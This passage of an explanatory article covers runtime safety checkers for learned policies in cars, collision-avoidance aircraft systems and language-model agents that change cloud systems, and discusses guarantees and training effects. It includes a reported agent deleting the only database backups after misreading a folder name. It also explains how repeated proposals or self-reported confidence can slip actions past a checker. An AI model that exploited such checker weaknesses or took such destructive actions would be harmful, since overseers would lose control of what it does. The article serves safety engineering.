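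### Stopping or asking a person

When no fallback is good enough, the system can stop the car, though this is dangerous in a fast lane. In the simulations with an obstacle in the car's lane, both designs with a safety program stopped the car in time, but it did not reach its destination in any of the runs.

Bansal and colleagues tested one way to avoid some of these stops. Before overriding the learned planner, the safety program sends it the obstacle's location and requests a new plan. The car follows the new plan if it passes the check and brakes otherwise. In a second simulator, whose planner could accept such information, the car completed its route in 29 of 39 runs. The method worked when the planner changed lanes before the car entered the braking zone. The safety proof assumes the car doesn't move while the planner computes, so a real system has to request the new plan early enough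 to leave time for both replanning and a full stop. At 20 m/s, the car travels 10 metres during each half-second of replanning.

Asking a person takes longer. If a driver took two seconds to respond and the car kept its speed, it would travel 40 metres before braking and then need another 33.3 metres to stop on a dry road. The system would have to ask while the gap was still at least 73.3 metres, almost as early as the wet-road rule would start braking.

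Software that manages servers may be able to wait for a human to review an action. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026), a paper on AI agents that change cloud systems, assumes that the median human review takes 12 minutes and that one in twenty takes more than 45. He and Yu chose these figures for comparison and didn't measure them. A long delay does little harm if the request is to tidy up old files, but a database that is about to run out of disk space may fail while the request waits.

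He and Yu also warn that people who review dozens of harmless requests an hour start approving them carelessly. An overcautious reference can therefore weaken the human check too, by filling the queue with false alarms.

### Aircraft: a complete table that can still be wrong

One reference algorithm for aircraft collision avoidance is nearly complete. ACAS Xu, a system for uncrewed aircraft, advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports no conflict. Its designers used a probabilistic model of how aircraft move to calculate scores for these options in advance, and stored the scores in a table. The table covers the system's whole operating range, but it takes up more than 2 GB, according to *Reluplex* (2017), a paper on verifying neural networks. Recent versions of one flight computer have only 512 MB of memory.

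Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen therefore trained neural networks to imitate the table (*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, 2018). The networks performed as well as the table in simulated encounters. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022), Bak and Tran worked backwards from every possible collision to check whether the networks' advice could have led there from a safe distance. They found that it could, even if the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed every instruction immediately and the other aircraft flew in a straight line. They didn't analyse the original table, which might fail in some of the same encounters.

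A hybrid design keeps the network and adds a small table of corrections for its mistakes. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues proposed one for ACAS Xu in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built and published versions for two simplified systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbing or descending. They train each network on every situation in the full table of correct advice, test it on the same situations, and store the correct advice wherever the network is wrong. In flight, the program rounds the current situation to the nearest one tested and uses the stored correction if there is one. Otherwise, it uses the network's advice.

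| | Turning | Climbing and descending |
|---|---|---|
| Situations in the grid | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Average share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the stored mistakes | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

This works because engineers have already compared the network with the reference table in every situation in the grid and know exactly where they differ, so the checker doesn't need to run the reference in flight. An answer took less than 0.06 milliseconds on a desktop computer, and the system needs only one per second.

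The savings in memory are less convincing. Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GiB needed for the real ACAS Xu, which covers far more situations than their simplified systems. A plain list with one byte for each situation in their grids would give the same answers as the hybrids and take less memory, only about 2 MiB and 35 MiB. They estimate that a more compact list of mistakes would shrink the larger hybrid to about 20 MiB. But the plain list could also be halved, because nine kinds of advice fit into half a byte, so the two methods would need roughly the same memory. The networks may still be worthwhile for a full-sized system. The team estimates that one section of it would contain 1.2 billion situations, compared with 53,792 in a section of the simplified turning system.

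The guarantee also covers only the grid points. The turning system has 41 bearings around the full circle, about 9 degrees apart, so rounding can shift the other aircraft's bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 10,000 feet, that is a sideways shift of about 785 feet, more than the 500 feet that counts as a near collision. The original table interpolates between neighbouring points instead of rounding. Damour and colleagues avoided the problem by proving agreement over whole regions between the points, but only for one pair of aircraft speeds and for aircraft at the same height.

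The full table can also give bad advice. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) examines the airliner version, which advises pilots to climb or descend. The researchers worked out which advice is provably safe when both aircraft fly straight, then compared it with the table at 648.6 billion points. A safer instruction was available at 2.3% of those points, assuming the pilot takes three seconds to react.

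In one such case, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute towards another that is 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate. If neither changes course, they pass each other's height after 12 seconds, while still well apart horizontally. The table's advisory for the climbing aircraft is not to climb. It levels off, the other one descends onto it, and they come within 67 feet of each other vertically about 20 seconds later. The table's estimate of the horizontal timing was wrong, and its developers began to correct this after seeing the result.

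The 2.3% doesn't measure how often aircraft would collide, because the analysis assumes that the pilot follows one instruction indefinitely, whereas the real system can revise its advice every second. The analysis also counts every point equally, however rarely aircraft meet in that way. But the finding does show that a policy can match the table and still be unsafe. A hybrid that corrected every disagreement would reproduce the table's errors, including any that the network had avoided. Jeannin and colleagues suggest checking the table's own advice against the provably safe set in flight and replacing it when necessary, which would treat the reference much as Simplex treats a learned policy.

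### Language-model agents: rules without a right answer

Nobody can list the right action for every request that a language model agent might receive when it repairs software or manages files, so there is usually no reference action to run in place of the agent's. Deterministic rules can only permit or forbid what the agent proposes. After a refusal, the agent has to try something else, stop or ask a person. Blending two actions rarely makes sense, because there is no useful midpoint between, for example, deleting a file and keeping it.

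Microsoft's *ADR 0004* (2026), a design decision for its toolkit for controlling agents, nevertheless keeps language models out of the decision to allow or deny an action. Written rules produce the same decision every time and take less than a millisecond, while guards that use language models add tens to hundreds of milliseconds and may be inconsistent. Microsoft acknowledges that any subtle judgement about open-ended text therefore has to be made elsewhere, for example when people write the rules.

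He and Yu give an example of what such rules can miss. An agent has to free disk space and finds a folder of backups named "active". It takes the name to mean that the backups are still being made, and deletes them. They are the only copies from which the database can be restored. The command is correctly written and the agent has permission to run it, so a rule engine would let it through unless a rule protected that folder.

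He and Yu also tested a rule engine on invented changes to cloud systems. It approved 34.7% of the unsafe changes and refused 2.1% of the safe ones. These percentages are best read as approximate. The test ran each of 120 unsafe changes five times, and a deterministic engine given the same input each time could have approved 34.2% or 35.0% of them, but no percentage in between. The engine received only the structured request, without the evidence behind it, so rules that also used that evidence might do better.

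A verdict of "permitted" means only that the action broke no written rule. The agent may still have misunderstood the situation, as in the backup example, or the action may not help with the task. Harm may also build up over several permitted steps. For example, a limit of 1,000 customer records per export does not stop an agent from making 1,000 exports. Rules about proposed actions also cannot catch an agent that fails to renew a security certificate, because there is no proposal to check.

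Even a rule about outcomes can check the wrong thing. He and Yu give an example of a request to remove old backups, with a condition meant to ensure that usable ones remain. The condition requires at least one storage volume labelled as a backup. If the agent emptied a volume without deleting it, the condition would still hold.

Their own solution adds a panel of two to seven language-model reviewers with different roles, such as database administrator and security auditor. The panel sees the evidence as well as the request, and a trusted program executes the change only if enough reviewers approve:

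| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The agent reviews its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel using one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Panel using different models | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The mixed panel did far better than the rules and took a median of 1.5 to 4.1 seconds per decision. But He and Yu work for the company whose system they tested, and they wrote the scenarios and the rules for labelling them. The result also depends on the reviewers making different mistakes. When He and Yu simulated reviewers whose errors always coincided, the mixed panel approved 8.4% of the unsafe changes.

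Microsoft's approach can be combined with the panel. If a change had to pass both the rules and the mixed panel, the system would approve at most 0.3% of the unsafe changes in this test and refuse between 3.1% and 5.2% of the safe ones. The rules would add little to the measured safety, but they would still block the actions they prohibit if an attacker misled every reviewer at once. Routine changes that are easy to undo could go through on the rules alone, leaving the panel to review deletions and other irreversible steps.

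## Whether the guarantee survives retries, new models and uncertain observations

Engineers retrain learned policies too often to repeat a full safety certification each time. If safety depended only on the checker and the fallback, a new policy would not need a new safety case (the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use). The Simplex proof suggests that this is possible, since it uses no facts about the policy, but it assumes that the checker knows the state of the system. Wan and colleagues work out what else is needed to keep safety independent of the policy when the sensors are imperfect and the policy can try again after a rejection.

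Some experimental evidence supports swapping policies. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes using the same learned safety filter with a human operator and then with a weak and a strong robot policy. The filter let the strong policy work without unnecessary overrides. But a safety case that does not rely on the policy has to hold for every possible policy, and only some of them can be tested.

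### Many chances to pass one test

Suppose a checker tests each proposed action separately and wrongly accepts a bad one 5% of the time. The policy proposes ten different bad actions in turn, and the system executes the first one that passes. If the tests make independent errors, the chance that at least one bad action passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

After 50 tries it is 0.92. This can happen even if the policy isn't malicious, as long as it proposes something different after each rejection.

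In the example that Wan and colleagues give, each test uses a different sensor reading with its own noise, so every new proposal is another chance for the noise to mislead the checker. If all the tests relied on the same reading and always erred together, retrying wouldn't help the policy at all. The worst case is when the errors never coincide, because the chances then simply add up:

| Bad proposals tried | Errors always coincide | Errors are independent | Worst case |
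|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% | 50% |
| 20 | 5% | 64% | 100% |
| 50 | 5% | 92% | 100% |

Some robots generate many candidate actions even when no action has been rejected. In *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 ways to score robot behaviour, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) describe systems such as RoboMonkey, which samples several actions and executes the one that a learned model scores highest. They argue that good average accuracy is enough for ranking ordinary candidates, but that a runtime check needs "no exploitable region" because the policy may in effect search for the checker's mistakes.

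A designer who limits the number of tries can make each test stricter. With at most ten tries, a false-acceptance rate of 0.5% per test keeps the chance of any false acceptance at or below 5%, no matter how the errors are related. Stricter tests cause more false rejections, and the method fails if the policy can retry indefinitely.

A designer can also set the threshold for a whole run. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a paper on AI agents that use software tools, tests this with a simulated judge over runs of 20 steps. A threshold designed to allow at most 5% unsafe runs allowed 4.86%. The simulation used known score distributions, which a real designer would have to estimate. The paper also gives a small example in which the checker performs better if it keeps a record of what it refused. The second proposal gets the same risk score whether or not the first looked dangerous, so a checker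 that uses only the current score can't distinguish the two cases and performs worse under the same limit on unsafe runs.

### Certifying a set of actions

To repair this, Wan and colleagues propose certifying a whole set of actions at once. An action is viable if it keeps the system safe and leaves it in a state from which the fallback can still take over. The checker computes the set of actions it will accept, and the method limits the chance that this set contains any unviable action. If that chance is 5%, the chance of executing an unviable action is at most 5% whether the policy makes 50 proposals or 5,000 for the same decision, because retrying doesn't change the set.

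For the car in the Simplex example, travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 45 metres, the set of acceptable actions is every acceleration up to about 0.9 m/s². The checker can calculate this set before the policy proposes an action.

Their first theorem is that, for each decision, the highest probability, over all policies, that the system executes an unviable proposal equals the probability that the set contains an unviable action. The system executes only proposals from the set, so it can execute an unviable one only if the set contains one. Conversely, a policy that knew the true state could propose an unviable action whenever the set contained one. A sound set is therefore necessary and sufficient for a limit on unviable proposals that holds for every policy. The worst-case policy knows the true state and all the sensor noise, which no real policy does, so a real one may do better than the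 limit.

The theorem assumes that the policy can't bypass the checker. If the policy writes directly to the motors in 1% of decisions and chooses an unviable action each time, the system executes an unviable action in at least 1% of decisions, however good the checker is.

The checker's own rules can also create a bypass. A checker can safely narrow its set of allowed actions to those the policy suggests, because removing actions can't add a bad one. But if it skips the test whenever the policy reports high confidence, a policy that always reports high confidence is never tested. NVIDIA's confidence-based evaluator would have this flaw if the confidence came from the end-to-end model.

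The theorem also covers only one checker. A car with separate checkers for steering and braking would need further analysis, because each would have to account for commands that the other admits.

### From one decision to a whole journey

Admitting only viable actions isn't enough to keep the system safe, because the fallback also has to work. Let αₜ be the chance that the set at decision *t* contains an unviable action, and let η be the chance that the design-time safety proof fails in use. The second part of the theorem says that the probability of any safety violation over *T* decisions is at most

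α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η.

Replacing the policy, even in the middle of a run, doesn't change this bound. The bound becomes less useful as the system makes more decisions. With a risk of 0.0001 per decision, a cooling plant that decides every five minutes accumulates a risk of at most 2.9% plus η in a day. For a robot that decides 20 times a second, the bound reaches 100% in just over eight minutes and no longer limits the risk.

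Sound sets and a valid fallback proof are sufficient for this part of the theorem to guarantee safety, but a system can stay safe without them. Suppose the checker wrongly lets the car hold 20 m/s at a gap of 42 metres. At the next decision 32 metres remain, but the fallback, which brakes at 6 m/s², needs 33.3 metres to stop, so holding speed wasn't viable. If the learned policy then brakes at 7 m/s², the car still avoids an accident because it stops in 28.6 metres.

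The value of η also has to hold for every policy. If engineers tested the brakes assuming the fallback takes over once a week, a new policy that triggers it every minute could overheat the brakes. The old safety case doesn't cover the new policy, even though the checker hasn't changed.

### What a deterministic check contributes

For fast systems, Wan and colleagues replace the sum of risks with a single guarantee for the whole run. The checker keeps a range of states that the system might be in, such as a gap of between 44 and 46 metres, and accepts only actions that are viable in every state in the range. The probability of a violation is then at most

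Γ + (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T) + η,

where Γ is the chance that the true state ever leaves the range during the run, and εₜ is the chance that the checker admits an action that isn't viable throughout the range.

If the check is a fixed calculation that always enforces this condition, every ε is zero and the bound is Γ + η. Apart from η, all the risk comes from estimating the state. Better sensors allow more actions without changing the risk limit. The car may hold its speed if the range is 44 to 46 metres, because even 44 is more than the required 43.3, but not if the range is 42 to 48.

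The calculation has to be correct for every state in the range. Determinism doesn't ensure this, because a neural network with frozen weights is deterministic but could still allow an action that is unviable in some of those states.

The range also has to be correct for all the measured quantities at once. If a checker uses 13 quantities and gives each its own 95% interval, all 13 intervals are right only 51% of the time when their errors are independent. If the errors are normally distributed, widening each interval from ±1.96 to ±2.89 standard deviations makes all 13 right at least 95% of the time, even when the errors are dependent. That 95% applies to a single moment, but Γ covers the whole run.

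A new policy can invalidate the range as well. Suppose engineers measured a distance sensor's errors while the old policy drove at up to 15 m/s. A new policy that drives at 25 m/s may produce larger errors, so the old figure for Γ no longer applies. Wan and colleagues warn that calibration on one system's trajectories doesn't by itself give a guarantee for every policy. Fixed limits on the sensor noise do give one if they hold under all conditions. Calibration is probably where the promise of a replaceable policy is most likely to fail in practice, because engineers usually calibrate a sensor on the data they have, which came from the old policy.

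### When the sensors can't separate two situations

Sometimes no checker can be both reliable and useful. At 20 m/s and a gap of 45 metres, the car can safely hold its speed on a dry road but not on a wet one. Three quantities matter here:

- α is the chance that, on the wet road, the accepted set contains an unviable action.
- β is the chance that, on the dry road, the checker refuses to let the car hold its speed, so its usefulness is 1 − β.
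- δ measures how well the available readings separate the two roads. It is the largest difference between the probabilities of any observable event on the dry road and on the wet one, so it is 0 if the readings look identical and 1 if they always reveal the road.

Wan and colleagues prove that

α + β + δ ≥ 1.

With α = 0.05, the checker may admit the action on a wet road at most 5% of the time. With δ = 0.1, it can be at most 10 percentage points more likely to admit the action on a dry road, so usefulness can't exceed 0.15 and β is at least 0.85. For the checker to admit the action 90% of the time on a dry road at the same risk, δ would have to be at least 0.85. These limits apply to any method that uses only the same readings, including a neural network or a person's judgment.

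More readings can help, but slowly. Suppose that each reading has normally distributed noise and that the average reading differs between the two roads by a tenth of a standard deviation. The formula that Wan and colleagues derive for such sensors limits δ to at most 0.05 times the square root of the number of readings, so reaching 0.85 takes at least 289 readings. At 50 readings a second, this takes almost six seconds, during which the car would travel more than 115 metres.

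Some actions can't be certified as safe even with unlimited sensor readings. A companion paper, *Observation Design for Certified Control Authority* (2026), proves this for safety limits that depend partly on something the sensors don't measure. Suppose a drone's manoeuvre is safe only if the force of the wind plus the pull of its cargo stays below some limit, and the drone measures only the wind. It can learn to tell a strong wind from a weak one almost perfectly, but it still can't certify the manoeuvre unless the design already limits the cargo's pull.

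The car can still be safe when its sensors can't tell whether the road is wet or dry. Its designers can rule out wet roads, for example by using it only in a dry warehouse. Alternatively, the checker can reject any action that isn't safe on both surfaces. It could then accept holding 20 m/s, for example, only when the gap is at least 76.7 metres. If no proposed action is safe on both surfaces, the fallback can take over, provided that its proof covers both.

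### Training behind the checker

The bounds hold regardless of how the policy was trained, so training it with the checker in place can't weaken them. But this training can change how well the policy performs and how it behaves without the checker.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the checker is a perfect filter, the best score a policy can eventually achieve behind it equals the best score among safe policies. A perfect filter corrects every unsafe action and leaves every safe one unchanged. Any safe policy can therefore act exactly as it would without the filter, and any other policy becomes safe once its actions pass through it. The result holds only if the policy keeps the same filter after training.

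In practice, filters don't always prevent violations. In tests with a simulated car, a filter that relied on a learned estimate of safety allowed some violations during training, while one that simulated the fallback's recovery before accepting each action allowed none.

Policies trained with a checker can come to depend on it. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 policies to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, then tested each with and without its checker. They concluded that policies sometimes become dependent. Dependence varied between policies that differed only in their random starting point, and it was less likely when training penalised the policy each time the checker intervened.

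Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, found a similar effect when they trained policies to steer around obstacles to a goal. These are the success rates from both studies, with the docking figures for one learning algorithm and one type of checker:

| Task | Training | With checker | Without checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docking in two dimensions | Checker only | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Checker and penalty | 73% | 46% |
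| Docking in three dimensions | Checker only | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Checker and penalty | 89% | 92% |
| Steering around obstacles | Checker only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Steering around obstacles | Checker and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

In the obstacle task, policies trained with neither a checker nor a penalty succeeded 51.4% of the time. Policies trained with only the checker succeeded less often than that when the checker was removed, probably because they had never been penalized for proposing unsafe actions.

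A policy can also depend on its checker even if its success rate is similar without it. With another type of checker, the docking policies that Hamilton and colleagues trained without a penalty succeeded 85% of the time with the checker and 83% without it. But the checker intervened in about 242 of 349 steps, and without it the policies broke the speed limits in about 155 of 230. Policies trained with neither a checker nor a penalty also broke the limits in about half of their steps, so the policies had never had a reason to learn the limits, rather than forgetting them because of the checker. With a penalty, violations fell to about one in 700 steps.

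How training records an intervention also affects how well the policy performs without the checker. Hamilton and colleagues trained one group of pendulum policies only on the checker's corrected actions. These policies kept the pole up for all 200 steps with the checker, but for an average of only 65 without it. This agrees with the results of Phan and colleagues' own pendulum test.

The size of the penalty for corrections can affect how well a policy performs without the filter. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight, with a maximum score of 250. With a small penalty, it scored 213 with the filter and 11 without. A penalty ten times as large gave 214 and 31, and one a hundred times as large gave 211 both with and without the filter, although the scores without it varied widely. Every version still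 broke some safety limits when the filter was off, so a good score without the filter doesn't show that the policy is safe without it.

Two other studies are harder to interpret. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), the filter corrected a drifting car less and less as training went on. This suggests the policy was learning to drive safely, but a test without the filter would be better evidence. *Learning When to Act* (2026) reports that policies that choose how long to wait between commands had to act more often without a checker. That test removed both the checker and the penalty, so it doesn't separate their effects.

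If a system will always keep its checker, training with it is usually worthwhile. A real drone that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained with the filter scored up to 316 out of 375, compared with 264 for one that had the filter added only after training and no penalty for breaking the limits. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) extend the result by Oh and colleagues to contests between two robots that both act safely, and also stress that training and deployment must use the same filter. *FAITH* (2026) uses the same approach so that the policy can adapt to interventions.

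Under the conditions that Wan and colleagues set, engineers can install a new policy without a new safety case. But if they install a stricter checker, they must retest the existing policy and may have to retrain it, because it learned to work with the old checker.

Yang and colleagues remove the checker after training, partly because sensor noise and limited computing power make it hard to run on a humanoid robot. Their robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without it. In the obstacle simulation, however, removing the checker raised the failure rate from 1% to 7.3%, even for policies trained with a penalty. Where a checker can run, the penalty is better used as a second layer of protection, to limit the damage if the checker fails or the policy's actions get past it.
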